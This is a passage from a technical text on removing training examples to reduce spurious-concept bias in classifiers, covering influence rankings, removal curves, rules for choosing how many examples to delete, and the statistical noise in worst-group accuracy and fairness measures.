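where TPR and TNR are the true positive and true negative rates and the numbers stand for the two racial groups. The absolute values keep the two gaps from cancelling. Model C in the first section had a Bias@C of zero, but on this measure it would score 0.40 out of a possible 2.

They deleted 5% of the training data at a time, up to 60%, retrained after each batch, and compared the results with random deletion. On COMPAS, deleting the first 10% cut unfairness by almost 70% and accuracy by 2%. With 70% of the records used for training, that 10% is about 370 examples.

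The main weakness of these figures is that they were measured on the same training data used to estimate each record's effect on unfairness, so the deletions may partly overfit that data. Bhatt and colleagues also scored examples on a validation set and measured unfairness on a separate test set. The first few percent of deletions still reduced unfairness on all four tabular datasets. But the COMPAS test set has only about 530 records. If these split evenly into four groups with about 70% accuracy each, sampling alone gives the sum of the two gaps a standard error of about 0.08.

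They marked the point on each curve where the examples with harmful scores run out, because unfairness should start to rise there. On COMPAS, influence functions gave 598 records harmful scores. That would be about 16% of the training data, so the 10% result comes before that point. The original model had classified 519 of the 598 correctly, so most of the harmful records were not the model's mistakes.

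The law-school dataset shows why it helps to look at what each batch contains. The task was to predict whether students would pass their first year, and the protected attribute was sex. Women made up 45% of the training data but 80% of the first 5% on the influence list, and the model performed poorly after that 5% was deleted. Bhatt and colleagues' method, which adds a penalty for choosing similar examples, had a first batch that was 50% women and a better removal curve.

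### Scoring once or after every batch

Both curves use one set of scores for the whole list. Those scores describe the original model, and they become less accurate as the training set changes.

*Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) proves that such lists can fail even for linear regression. An example's *leverage*, h, measures how strongly it pulls the fitted line towards itself. The influence-function estimate leaves out a factor of 1/(1 − h), so it underestimates the effect of deleting examples with high leverage. Restoring this factor corrects the estimates for single deletions, but estimates for groups can still be wrong in two ways.

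*Amplification* is the redundancy problem described earlier, in which similar examples matter more together than their separate scores suggest. Deleting c identical copies has

c(1 − h) / (1 − c·h)

times the effect of deleting one, which is always more than c. For example, the mean of 1, 2, 3, 10 and 10 is 5.2, and each number has a leverage of 1/5. Deleting one 10 lowers the mean by 1.2, and deleting both lowers it by 3.2, or 2.67 times as much.

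*Cancellation* is the opposite problem. Two examples can each have a large effect when deleted alone, but once the first is gone, deleting the second moves the model back. Deleting the top two examples on the list is then worse than deleting only the first.

Recomputing the scores after each deletion partly solves both problems, and Hu and colleagues found that it also helped with classification and neural networks. It can also shorten the list of harmful examples. When Bhatt and colleagues recomputed the scores after every deletion on COMPAS, no harmful examples remained after two deletions, whereas scoring only once gave 598. The two counts may come from scoring on different data, so they aren't strictly comparable. On the other three tabular datasets, unfairness kept falling over the ten deletions they tried.

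Ten deletions are weak evidence about the effect of deleting thousands, and recomputing the scores after each deletion would be too slow for a large network. Bhatt and colleagues suggest recomputing after a few batches. A quick first test is to rescore once, halfway to the planned *k*, and draw the rest of the curve twice, using the old scores and then the new ones. If the two curves stay within each other's error bands, the original scores are probably good enough.

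### When random deletion beats every ranking

Freese and Theunissen tested two difficulty scores across almost the whole range of *k*, using synthetic data, handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. The scores were the early-training error, EL2N, and the *forgetting score*, which counts how often a network gets an example right and then wrong again during training. The researchers deleted the easiest examples first, as earlier studies had done to save computing time. They measured ordinary accuracy, with no spurious concept involved.

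Deleting about 40% of the synthetic data, 90% of the digits and 40% of CIFAR-10 caused almost no loss of accuracy in the networks. Deleting the same amounts at random did nearly as well, trailing the rankings by about 2 points on CIFAR-10 and by less on the other two datasets. A flat curve may therefore just mean that the dataset has many redundant examples.

When very little data remained, random deletion beat both rankings and their reversed versions, and the reversed versions beat the originals. Freese and Theunissen attribute this to an example's value depending on what else is in the dataset. An easy picture of a cat adds little when there are thousands like it, but a ranking that deletes easy pictures first eventually deletes them all, while random deletion keeps a few of each kind.

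This matters for debiasing because group balancing can leave very small datasets, as it does on Waterbirds. With so few examples left, choosing at random within each group is hard to beat, and a ranking that did well at small *k* may do worse than random choice.

Wrong labels had a larger effect. Freese and Theunissen gave 30% of the training examples random wrong labels, and accuracy collapsed as they deleted the easiest examples. Mislabeled examples are hard to learn, so they stayed in the dataset while correctly labeled ones were deleted. If the ranking had separated the two perfectly, mislabeled examples would have made up half of the remaining data after 40% of the examples were deleted, and all of it after 70%. Deleting the hardest examples first raised accuracy instead. On the digits and CIFAR-10, the reversed EL2N ranking did about as well as an oracle that deleted the known mislabeled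 examples first.

A rising curve can come from cleaning up labels, as may have happened with D3M on CelebA age. Freese and Theunissen's datasets are small and their label errors are artificial, so the exact crossover points won't carry over to other data. An oracle curve is still useful on any benchmark where the researchers introduced the problem themselves, because it shows how much improvement was possible.

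### Five shapes

The table gives five invented results, each from a dataset with 10,000 training examples. Every cell shows worst-group accuracy in percent, followed by Bias@C in points.

| Shape | *k* = 0 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early drop in bias, then plateau | 64 / 36 | 78 / 15 | 80 / 12 | 80 / 12 | 81 / 11 |
| Peak | 64 / 36 | 72 / 24 | 82 / 4 | 75 / −10 | 62 / −30 |
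| Straight line | 64 / 36 | 67 / 31 | 70 / 26 | 73 / 21 | 76 / 16 |
| No better than random | 64 / 36 | 66 / 33 | 68 / 30 | 69 / 28 | 71 / 25 |
| (random majority deletion for the row above) | 64 / 36 | 65 / 34 | 68 / 30 | 70 / 27 | 71 / 25 |
| Every group gets worse | 64 / 36 | 62 / 28 | 60 / 21 | 58 / 16 | 56 / 12 |

**Early drop, then plateau.** The first 500 deletions produce most of the drop in bias, which suggests that a small set of examples caused most of the bias and that the ranking found it. In that case, the exact number of deletions matters little. Mulchandani and Kim reported a similar result on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, where their method worked well over a wide range of deletion levels. The remaining 11 points of bias may exist because the ranking missed some confounded examples, the model is picking up a related concept, or texts with the concept are harder to classify. Deleting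 more examples from the same list won't help with any of these.

In a curve with a **peak**, worst-group accuracy rises to 82% and then falls below its starting value. Bias@C changes sign during the fall, so the concept pushes predictions towards the other class. This suggests that too many examples were deleted from one group. If Bias@C had stayed near zero while accuracy fell, too little training data would be the more likely cause. On a trade-off plot, the curve doubles back after the peak, and the later points are usually dominated by earlier ones.

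Debiasing methods other than deletion can also produce a peak. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) varied an exponent that controls how strongly training favours minority groups, with three seeds at each setting. Worst-group accuracy peaked at an exponent of about 1.8 on Waterbirds and 1.2 on CelebA and MetaShift. A setting that works on one dataset may therefore be well past the peak on another.

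If the curve is a **straight line**, each batch of 500 deletions helps about as much as the one before. Either the bias comes from many examples that contribute equally, or the ranking fails to put the more influential examples first. The improvement is still continuing at the largest *k* tested, so the grid needs larger values. Extrapolating the line would be a mistake, because deleting enough examples from one group eventually reverses the correlation.

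**Ranking does no better than random.** The ranked curve and the random majority curve both rise by 7 points. The deletions reduced the bias, but only by changing the group balance, and choosing at random from the same groups would have done that with less work. Without the control, this row would look like a weaker version of the straight line. If random deletion from the *whole* dataset also gave the same curve, group balance couldn't be the reason, and the number of training steps would be the first thing to check.

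**Every group gets worse.** Bias@C falls from 36 to 12 points, almost exactly as in the first row, but worst-group accuracy falls as well. The accuracies of the four groups show what happened:

| | *k* = 0 | *k* = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, with the concept | 96% | 66% |
| Positive, without the concept | 88% | 62% |
| Negative, with the concept | 64% | 56% |
| Negative, without the concept | 92% | 64% |

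The gaps closed because accuracy fell further in the better groups than in the worst one. A model that guessed at random between two classes would have 50% accuracy in every group and a Bias@C of zero, so any deletion that ruins the model will eventually look fair on this measure.

Worst-group accuracy reveals the problem here, but Mulchandani and Kim point out that with more than two classes, it can't distinguish a model that relies on the concept from one that has too little data to learn the task. They instead measure *spurious misclassifications*, the share of test examples from one class that carry another class's concept and that the model assigns to that other class. This share is high if a network mistakes dog sleds for skis because of the snow. If the network has only become worse at recognising dog sleds, its mistakes should spread over the other classes too.

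## Choosing the number to delete

A removal curve consists of many trained models, and there are several rules for picking one. The numbers of deletions they select can differ by thousands, even on the same curve. When the validation set is small, a single rule can also give very different answers depending on which validation examples were sampled.

### Six rules on one table

In a hypothetical training set of 20,000 examples, 4,000 have a negative alignment score, meaning that D3M predicts they hurt the classifier's performance on the groups where it does badly. The smallest validation group has 400 examples.

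| *k* | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Bias@C (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.0% | 60.0% | 36 |
| 500 | 93.7% | 70.0% | 25 |
| 1,000 | 93.2% | 76.0% | 17 |
| 1,500 | 92.8% | 78.5% | 13 |
| 2,000 | 92.3% | 80.0% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 91.2% | 81.0% | 5 |
| 4,000 | 89.8% | 80.0% | 1 |
| 6,000 | 86.0% | 74.0% | −9 |

Write acc(*k*) for average accuracy, worst(*k*) for worst-group accuracy and bias(*k*) for the size of Bias@C, ignoring its sign. Six common rules then give five different answers:

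| Rule | Formula | Chosen *k* |
|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-group accuracy | largest worst(*k*) | 3,000 |
| Least bias within a stated accuracy loss | smallest bias(*k*) with acc(0) − acc(*k*) ≤ 1 point | 1,000 |
| Weighted sum | largest acc(*k*) − r · bias(*k*), with r = 0.2 | 2,000 |
| Bend of the curve | largest y(*k*) − x(*k*), with both axes rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 1,500 |
| Sign of the attribution score | number of examples with Aᵢ < 0 | 4,000 |
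| One standard error | smallest *k* with worst(*k*) ≥ highest worst-group accuracy − its standard error | 2,000 |

Choosing the number of deletions with the **highest worst-group accuracy** makes sense if only the worst group matters and the validation set is large enough to measure its accuracy. Here, going from 2,000 to 3,000 deletions lowers average accuracy by 1.1 points and raises worst-group accuracy by 1 point, which could easily be noise.

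The **accuracy limit** requires someone to decide how much accuracy loss is acceptable, and it rules out any number of deletions that goes even slightly over the limit. With a limit of 1 point, 1,500 deletions fail by 0.2 points, so the answer is 1,000. Raising the limit to 2 points doubles the answer to 2,000.

In the **weighted sum**, r is the number of points of average accuracy worth giving up to remove one point of bias. The first 500 deletions lower accuracy by 0.03 points for each point of bias they remove, and the step from 3,000 to 4,000 lowers it by 0.35. The best number of deletions is therefore 500 for r = 0.05 and 4,000 for r = 0.5. At r = 0.2, the scores for 1,500 and 3,000 deletions are only 0.1 below the best score. The weighted sum treats a point of bias as worth the same whether Bias@C falls from 36 to 35 or from 2 to 1. If the trade-off curve has a dent, no value of r will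 select a model inside it, although an accuracy limit can.

The **bend** is the point after which further deletions bring much less improvement. Kneedle, a general method for finding bends, rescales both axes to run from 0 to 1 and picks the point furthest above the diagonal. The full method also smooths the curve and has a sensitivity setting. At 1,500 deletions, x is 1,500/6,000 = 0.25 and y is (78.5 − 60)/(81 − 60) = 0.88, so the gap y − x is 0.63, the largest in the table.

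Because of this rescaling, it makes no difference whether the horizontal axis counts examples or percentages. But the range of the axis does matter:

| Horizontal axis | Bend |
|---|---|
| Linear, ending at 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Linear, ending at 6,000 | 1,500 |
| Linear, ending at 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Logarithm of *k* + 1, ending at 6,000 | 3,000 |

(The third row assumes that worst-group accuracy at 8,000 is still above 60%.) Only the axis has changed; the models between 1,000 and 3,000 are the same. A bend judged by eye moves in the same way when someone stretches the plot. The bend also shows only where returns diminish. It doesn't measure how much bias remains or how much the deletions reduce accuracy.

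The **one-standard-error rule**, which comes from statistics, selects the simplest model that does about as well as the best. The standard error of 81% on 400 examples is √(0.81 × 0.19 / 400), or 2.0 points, so any *k* with at least 79.0% qualifies, and 2,000 is the smallest. The rule assumes that deleting less is better when the results are hard to tell apart, which is reasonable because the extra data usually help the other groups. Oddly, a less precise measurement leads to a smaller deletion. With 133 validation examples instead of 400, the standard error would be 3.4 points and the rule would select 1,500.

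### The sign rule or a search

Deleting every example with a negative score requires no trade-off curve, so the model doesn't have to be retrained for every *k* on the grid. This rule assumes that the effects of single deletions are additive and that an example with no effect on the bias scores zero. Noise can break the second assumption. If 10,000 training examples had no effect on the bias, noise would still put about half of their scores slightly below zero, and the rule would delete about 5,000 harmless examples.

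Jain and colleagues considered both this rule and a search for the *k* with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set. They used the sign rule for their main results, but it slightly overshot on CelebA age, so they suggest that a search might do better.

On ImageNet, with images assigned to groups by hand, the sign rule deleted too many examples, so *k* was chosen by search instead. Each run targeted one class, and the loss weights in the score left out the other classes. A photograph of another kind of fish might slightly hurt the classifier on tench, and so get a negative score, while being useful for its own class. This probably explains why the rule overestimated *k*. The count of negative scores is therefore a good upper end for a small grid (say, half, three quarters and all of the count), but a poor final answer when the score leaves out groups or classes that matter.

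D3M already uses the validation examples to calculate the scores, so if a search also uses them to choose *k*, errors in the ranking and in the choice of *k* can reinforce each other. Splitting the validation set avoids this but makes estimates from each half noisier. For a group of 133 examples, an accuracy of 80% measured on half of them has a standard error of 4.9 percentage points.

### How noise misleads

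The smallest group in the Waterbirds validation set has those 133 images. If a classifier gets 80% of them right, the standard error is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 133) ≈ 3.5 points

so a 95% interval runs from about 73% to 87%. On a curve measured this way, the worst-group accuracies from 1,500 to 4,000 deletions in the invented table would be indistinguishable.

Picking the best point makes the problem worse, because a model can come out on top partly through an overestimate of its accuracy. Suppose ten models all have a true accuracy of 80%. If their measurement errors are independent, the highest of the ten measured accuracies is on average 1.54 standard errors too high. That is about 5 points, so the top model would appear to be about 85% accurate.

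Models tested on the same images share some of their luck. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two models, the average overstatement is

1.54 × standard error × √(1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.75, it falls from 5.3 to 2.7 points. Neighbouring points on a removal curve come from nearly the same training data, so their errors may be strongly correlated, but the correlation has to be measured.

Taking the minimum over several groups has the opposite effect. If two groups both have a true accuracy of 80% and a standard error of 3.5 points, the lower of the two measurements averages about 78%. The two effects won't generally cancel, so the validation figure for the chosen model can't serve as an estimate of its performance.

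The remedy is to measure the selected model once, on a separate test set that played no part in the ranking or the choice of *k*. Reddy, Sharma and colleagues did without this step in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Algorithms in Representation Learning through Fairness Metrics*. They trained about 3,000 models and reported the best test-set value for each measure separately, so the accuracy and fairness figures for one method could come from different settings. They did this openly, to show how much bias remained even under the most favourable reading. But such a table can't be used to choose a compromise between accuracy and fairness, because there may be no single model with both values.

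*Paired comparisons* help with the choice itself. They use only the examples on which two models disagree. Say that, of the 133 images, model A gets 8 right that model B gets wrong, and B gets 4 right that A gets wrong. A leads by 4 images, or 3.0 points. The standard error of that lead is

√(8 + 4 − (8 − 4)² / 133) / 133 ≈ 2.6 points

Treating the two accuracies as unrelated would give 4.9 points. The lead is still not convincing, though a 6-point lead with the same amount of disagreement would be convincing.

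Another check is to resample the validation examples with replacement within each group, recalculate the whole curve and apply the rule again, repeating this a thousand times. If the rule gives 1,000 deletions in a third of the samples and 4,000 in another third, the validation set isn't enough to choose between them. This check takes little compute because it needs no retraining, but for the same reason it doesn't measure the variation between training runs.

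Delzer and Bender show that selection can fail badly when the validation set has too few examples. Most of their validation sets had only two images in each minority group, so a group's accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A classifier with a true accuracy of 70% would get both images right, and score 100%, about half the time. In one experiment on hair colour, they had to choose the network layer at which to suppress gender. Validation accuracy, averaged over groups, was highest at layer 1, but test accuracy was highest at layer 6.

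In another of Delzer and Bender's experiments, using group DRO on smiling faces, worst-group accuracy was 4.8% with the true group labels and 40.8% with less accurate labels from SpRAy. Worse labels shouldn't help that much, and Delzer and Bender attribute such reversals to unreliable model selection. Choosing *k* from two examples would be no more reliable than choosing a layer that way.

### Why bias is harder to measure than accuracy

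Average accuracy uses every test example, but the size of the smaller group limits how precisely you can measure a gap between groups. With 1,000 test examples and 80% accuracy, the standard error of the average is 1.3 points. If 50 of them form one group and 950 the other, the standard error of the gap is 5.8 points.

The problem is often larger in practice. In *Debiasing classifiers*, Agrawal, Bischl and colleagues (2020) applied three debiasing methods to random forests in nine experiments on tabular data such as credit and income records. They repeated each experiment on 100 different train-test splits. The uncertainty in the fairness measure was "usually an order of magnitude larger" than the uncertainty in accuracy. In nearly all the experiments, the results varied widely between splits, and on many splits the debiased classifier was less fair than the original.

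The factor of ten may not apply to Bias@C, because Agrawal and colleagues measured fairness as a ratio of two rates, which can vary a lot when the rates are small. The cause, a group's small share of the data, still applies. Their formula for the variance of the trade-off divides the part that comes from each group's fairness estimate by that group's share of the data. All else being equal, a group with a 1% share adds ten times as much variance as a group with a 10% share.

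They also tried partial debiasing, for example by using weights between 1 and the full correction. In 12 of the 27 combinations of experiment and method, this gave fairer classifiers on new data than full debiasing. None of the three methods deletes examples, so this is only indirect evidence about *k*, but it favours rules that tend to delete fewer examples, such as the one-standard-error rule, over rules that reduce the measured bias to zero.

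### Confidence bands for the trade-off curve

A band around the trade-off curve shows which differences the data can support. In *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024) evaluated the same model on two random samples of test data from COMPAS, a dataset of criminal records. Over part of the range, one sample's trade-off curve looked clearly worse than the other's.

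Their band is for the best achievable curve, meaning the lowest bias that any model of a given type can have at each level of accuracy. The upper edge works like this:

1. Set aside calibration data that played no part in training.
2. For a trained model, calculate a lower bound L on its accuracy and an upper bound U on its bias, each with at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong.
3. With at least 95% confidence, the model then has an accuracy of at least L and a bias of at most U. The lowest achievable bias at accuracy L therefore can't be higher than U.

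This holds even for a badly trained model, though the bound may then be loose. The lower edge is harder to find because a better model might exist that nobody has trained. Taufiq and colleagues estimate that gap by training a few extra models, usually two, and lowering the edge until none of them falls below it.

The band can distinguish poor results due to chance from those due to a poor method. Across all the datasets, 45% of the results from one adversarial debiasing method lay above the band's upper edge, compared with 2% of those from models trained separately with a simple fairness penalty.

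A single network that takes the strength of the fairness penalty as an extra input can replace dozens of separately trained models. This shortcut doesn't work for deletion, because each *k* means a different training set. But the upper edge needs only one trained model at a time, so it also works for the models on a removal curve.

The width of the band depends on the method behind the bounds. Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes almost nothing about the data, gives a 95% interval of

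± √(ln(2 / 0.05) / 2n)

For n = 133, that is ±11.8 points, compared with ±6.8 from the usual normal approximation. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) found Hoeffding's bounds too conservative to be of much use in practice on its datasets and relied on Student's t-test.

The normal approximation is unreliable in very small groups. If a model gets two out of two examples right, the estimated standard error of its accuracy is zero. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) switches to Bayesian intervals for small groups. If every accuracy is assumed equally likely beforehand, the 95% Bayesian interval for this example runs from 29% to 99%.

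Each of these intervals covers one model. Someone who chooses a model after looking at the whole curve needs all the intervals to hold at once. A simple correction is to divide the 5% error rate by the number of models, which for eight values of *k* widens the Hoeffding interval to ±14.7 points.

Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, study the error that comes from limited training data. Even with perfect measurement, this error keeps a model from reaching the intended point on the curve. For linear models and two groups, they prove a bound on the deviation that holds along the entire curve at once. The bound shrinks with the square root of each group's size, so halving it takes four times as many examples. They also find that limited data can raise one group's error while lowering the other's, so that the model favours a different group than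 its designer intended. Since deletion reduces the training data, this error may well grow with *k*.

Sometimes labels are missing for part of the population. For example, a lender sees whether people repay only if it lends to them. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, 2026) develops tests and confidence sets for the trade-off curve in such cases.

### When the validation set has no group labels

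Calculating worst-group accuracy or Bias@C requires group labels, which no method can fully replace. Jain and colleagues point out that one can always put all of a classifier's mistakes into a single group, which then has an accuracy of zero. Any substitute for the labels therefore has to assume something about which groups matter.

The easiest substitute is the accuracy of the worst *class*. *Change is Hard* (2023) compared several measures for deciding when to stop training, on six datasets and with many debiasing methods. The table gives the average loss in worst-group accuracy compared with an ideal choice based on the group labels:

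| Measure used for the choice | Loss |
|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | 1.8 points |
| Average of the class accuracies | 2.7 points |
| Smallest difference between class accuracies | 2.7 points |
| Overall accuracy | 15.0 points |

Worst-class accuracy did surprisingly well, but it can only detect a failure that lowers the accuracy of a whole class. Suppose the validation set has the same skew as the Waterbirds training set, where 5% of waterbirds are on land. Improving accuracy on those birds by 20 points would raise accuracy on all waterbirds by just 1 point, and a small loss on the other 95% would cancel it. Worst-class accuracy would also rise if a *k* merely shifted the classifier towards the weaker class.

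Overall accuracy can work for choosing the number to delete if the validation set doesn't share the training set's skew. When *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* dropped all validation group labels on Waterbirds and used mean accuracy to choose its settings, worst-group accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 90.9% with the labels. The paper attributes this result to validation data that resemble the test data. Collecting a validation set from the place where the classifier will be used may therefore help more than a clever selection rule.

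Another option is to find groups automatically and treat them as the true groups. AUTO-D3M does this with attribution scores, and Jain and colleagues also chose its settings without true group labels. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) tunes its settings on a validation score, apparently the worst accuracy across the groups its own method discovered. If the discovered groups miss the spurious concept, the ranking and the choice of *k* will both be wrong, and the curve will not show the error.

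A person can also judge the classifier's reasons directly. Delzer and Bender describe a measure called *feedback accuracy*, which uses an image generator to change each picture just enough to flip the classifier's prediction. A person then judges whether the true class has changed too. If swapping a lake for a forest was enough to flip the prediction, the true class hasn't changed, and the classifier was relying on the background. The share of flips that change the true class should rise as the classifier relies less on the concept. Measuring this requires a good image generator and many new human judgements for every *k*.

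Labelling a modest validation set by hand is often more practical. For a standard error of 2 points at 80% accuracy, each group needs 400 examples. If the minority makes up 5% of a class, a random sample needs about 8,000 examples of that class to include 400 from the minority. A concept score can find likely minority examples faster, but sampling only high-scoring examples would leave out the cases that the detector misses.

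Claims that a method works "without group labels" should be checked, because the method may still use those labels to select the final model. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) reports using worst-group accuracy to select the final model for every method it compared, including those that ignore groups in training.

### The exchange between accuracy and bias

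Even with better measurement, we would still have to decide whether the gain for the worst group justifies the added errors for everyone else. In the invented table, deleting 3,000 examples raises worst-group accuracy from 60% to 81% and lowers average accuracy from 94.0% to 91.2%. If 10,000 people use the classifier once each and 200 of them belong to the worst group, that group gets 42 fewer errors and everyone else gets 322 more. The decision depends on what the errors do to people and on who already bears most of them.

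Fallah and colleagues make the same point about the weight in a weighted sum. If 90% of the population belongs to one group, giving that group's error rate a weight of 0.9 counts every person equally, while a weight of 0.5 counts the two groups equally. Both weights are defensible, and the choice between them can't be settled with data. The other rules involve the same kind of judgement, but less visibly. For example, maximising worst-group accuracy gives no weight to errors in the other groups.

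It is best to choose the rule before seeing the curve. The six rules above gave deletion counts from 1,000 to 4,000, and changing r extended the range down to 500, so someone who prefers a particular model could find a defensible rule that selects it. Trying several rules and keeping the most flattering result also adds another round of selection, which makes the result look better than it is, just as picking the best of ten models does.

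Taufiq and colleagues oppose a uniform fairness limit for all datasets, because near-perfect fairness reduces accuracy slightly on some and a lot on others. A limit set without knowing the trade-off might be impossible to meet, or so loose that it has no effect. That is a good reason to look at a trade-off curve first, but it can be a pilot curve, drawn from data that will not be used in the final choice.

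If there isn't enough data for a pilot, one can fix the exchange rate *r* instead of a limit. The resulting *k* then depends on the dataset and is smaller where accuracy falls steeply. Either way, the written plan should specify the rule, its constants, the weighting used in the average and the largest loss allowed for any single group. It should also specify what to do if no *k* qualifies, such as keeping the original classifier.

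## What happens when the deleted examples were not confounded

A good rule for choosing *k* limits the harm from deleting examples, but the deleted examples may not have caused the bias. A deletion can go wrong in four ways. The concept may affect the correct label, so the model should use it. The model may not use the concept at all. The detector may have flagged an example that doesn't carry the concept. Or the concept may be spurious, but the examples that carry it also contain other information needed for training.

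### The concept affects the correct label

In MultiNLI, negation words are a spurious concept, but they also help to determine the correct label. Joshi and colleagues describe such concepts with two probabilities:

- The *probability of necessity* is the chance that the correct label would change if someone replaced the concept in an example that has both the concept and the label.
- The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that adding the concept to an example with neither would produce the label.

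Suppose people rewrite 100 contradictions without their negation words, and 70 stop being contradictions. They then add a negation word to 100 pairs that are not contradictions, and 20 become contradictions. The probability of necessity is 0.7 and the probability of sufficiency is 0.2. For a director's name in a film review, both probabilities would be close to zero. Joshi and colleagues call both negation and the director's name spurious because neither is enough to determine the label, but a good classifier uses negation and ignores the name.

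A concept can be necessary for predicting the label without being correlated with it, like "not" in balanced reviews. In one of the synthetic tasks, a sequence's label is 1 when exactly one of two conditions is true: the first two characters match, or the symbol 2 appears somewhere. If the conditions are independent and each is true half the time, a model that ignored the symbol would do no better than chance.

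The group counts given earlier imply that MultiNLI has about 11,100 contradictions with a negation word. Making negation independent of the label would take about 9,600 deletions, or two thirds of the training pairs with negation. The classifier would gain less from predicting "contradiction" for every pair containing "not", but it would also have far fewer sentences for learning how "not" changes the meaning of the words around it. Eisenstein adds that the frequency of negation may differ between datasets, so a classifier that works only where negation is rare hasn't learned the task.

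Balancing can still help with such a concept. Joshi and colleagues suggest that this is because the rare combinations then make up more of the training data. But when they repeatedly erased word overlap from a model's activations, accuracy on the minority group fell sharply at about the point where probes could no longer detect it. Erasing "!!" caused no comparable drop. So deleting every example that carries a concept is the wrong goal when the concept has a high probability of necessity.

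### The model does not use the concept

If the classifier already ignores a concept, deleting the examples that carry it can't reduce the bias. It only shrinks the training set, which can hurt the group the deletion was meant to help.

Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, worked out when this happens in a linear model that predicts a number from *d* input features. The majority and minority groups have the same distribution of inputs, but their true coefficients may differ. Majority examples pull the model away from the minority's coefficients if the two groups' coefficients differ, but provide more data for estimating them if they are the same.

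Let π be the majority's share of the *n* training examples. Subsampling to equal groups keeps all (1 − π)n minority examples and the same number from the majority, which leaves 2(1 − π)n examples. With π = 0.8, that is 40% of the data.

The model is *overparameterised* when it has more coefficients than training examples. Many sets of coefficients then fit the data perfectly, and the analysis assumes that training picks the smallest. These *n* examples say nothing about most combinations of the *d* features, and in those directions the fitted coefficients are zero. The examples cover a share n/d of all directions. If S is the sum of the squared true coefficients and τ² is the variance of the noise in the labels, the minority's expected error under a shared rule approaches

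S(1 − n/d) + τ² / (d/n − 1)

for large *n* and *d*. The first term is the signal in the directions that no example covers, and the second is the noise that the model has fitted. With invented values of d = 2,000, S = 1, τ² = 0.1 and π = 0.8, subsampling 1,000 examples has this effect:

| | Examples | Directions covered | Missed signal | Noise | Minority error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before subsampling | 1,000 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
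| After subsampling | 400 | 20% | 0.80 | 0.025 | 0.825 |

The minority's error rises by more than a third, although subsampling removed none of its examples.

Under the formula, subsampling can still reduce the error when *n* is just below *d*, because the noise term is very large there and having fewer examples shrinks it. With 1,900 examples instead of 1,000, subsampling reduces the error from 1.95 to 0.68. Maity and colleagues found that subsampling did worse only when the groups shared a rule, so their result allows for cases where the groups share a rule and subsampling does not do worse.

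A simpler calculation shows how different the rules must be for subsampling to pay off. Suppose the task is to estimate a single number, the minority's average, and the majority's average differs from it by Δ. The average of all the data is off by πΔ, and the average of the subsampled data by Δ/2. Subsampling also raises the variance from τ²/n to τ²/(2(1 − π)n). It reduces the expected squared error when

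(π² − ¼)Δ² > (τ²/n) · (1/(2(1 − π)) − 1)

With π = 0.8, this means Δ² > 3.8τ²/n. For n = 1,000 and τ = 1, a difference of just over 0.06 is enough. So with plenty of data, even a small difference between the groups justifies subsampling. Subsampling is riskiest when data are scarce or the groups do not differ.

Maity and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a model closer to a neural network, a two-layer network with a random first layer. Subsampling helped most when the two groups' rules were far apart, and it did slightly worse than training on everything when the rules were close and the network was large. Both models predict numbers rather than classes, and neither could use a background to tell the groups apart because the groups have identical inputs, so the numerical results don't transfer to Waterbirds. But the harm came from deleting examples that teach the same rule for every group,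 and such examples are worth keeping in Waterbirds too.

### The example was flagged wrongly

Detector errors can do more damage than their overall rate suggests, because they can fall on a very small group. Suppose someone deletes 500 Waterbirds images that a detector flagged as waterbirds on water, and 17 of them show waterbirds on land. Only 3.4% of the deletions are wrong, but they remove 30% of the 56 images of waterbirds on land, which train the network not to rely on the background.

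Wrongly deleting an example is still a milder error than adding a bad counterexample. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, built a version of Waterbirds with two spurious concepts, the background and a watermark, and retrained networks on edited images. Worst-group accuracy was 93.4% when the edits changed only the background, but fell to 63.4% when 5% of the training images contained a bird of the other class under the original label. Such edits train the network on mislabeled images, while a wrong deletion only removes a correctly labeled one. A detector that is accurate enough for pruning may therefore not be accurate enough for selecting generated images.

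### The examples also teach something else

In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are pictured on water. These images may teach the classifier to rely on the background, but they are also its main source of information about what waterbirds look like. Deleting all of them would remove any gull species that appears only at sea.

A less obvious loss is that the spurious feature may have been giving the model the right answer in situations that the training data don't cover. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows this with a single training example. The true target is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are core features. The spurious feature is s = z₁ + αz₂, so it adds no information beyond z₁ and z₂. The training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2.

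1. Without s, the smallest weights that fit the example give the prediction 2z₁.
2. With s available, the model can fit the example with smaller weights by predicting z₁ + s. The squared weights add up to 2 instead of 4.
3. Substituting for s turns that prediction into 2z₁ + αz₂.
4. The correct weight on z₂ is 2. The model with s is off by |α − 2|, and the model without s is off by 2.

Removing the spurious feature therefore makes the model worse whenever α is between 0 and 4. With more features, the effect differs between groups. If the spurious feature happens to push predictions in the right direction along one unseen feature and the wrong direction along another, removing it makes predictions worse for people who vary in the first and better for people who vary in the second. Khani and Liang prove that removing s can raise the error even in balanced data, where s and y are independent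 in both the training and the test sets.

They also trained small networks on 1,000 CelebA faces to predict whether a person was wearing lipstick. The spurious feature, whether the person wore earrings, was either available to the network as an extra input or not:

| Group | Share of faces | With the earrings feature | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
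| Only earrings | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
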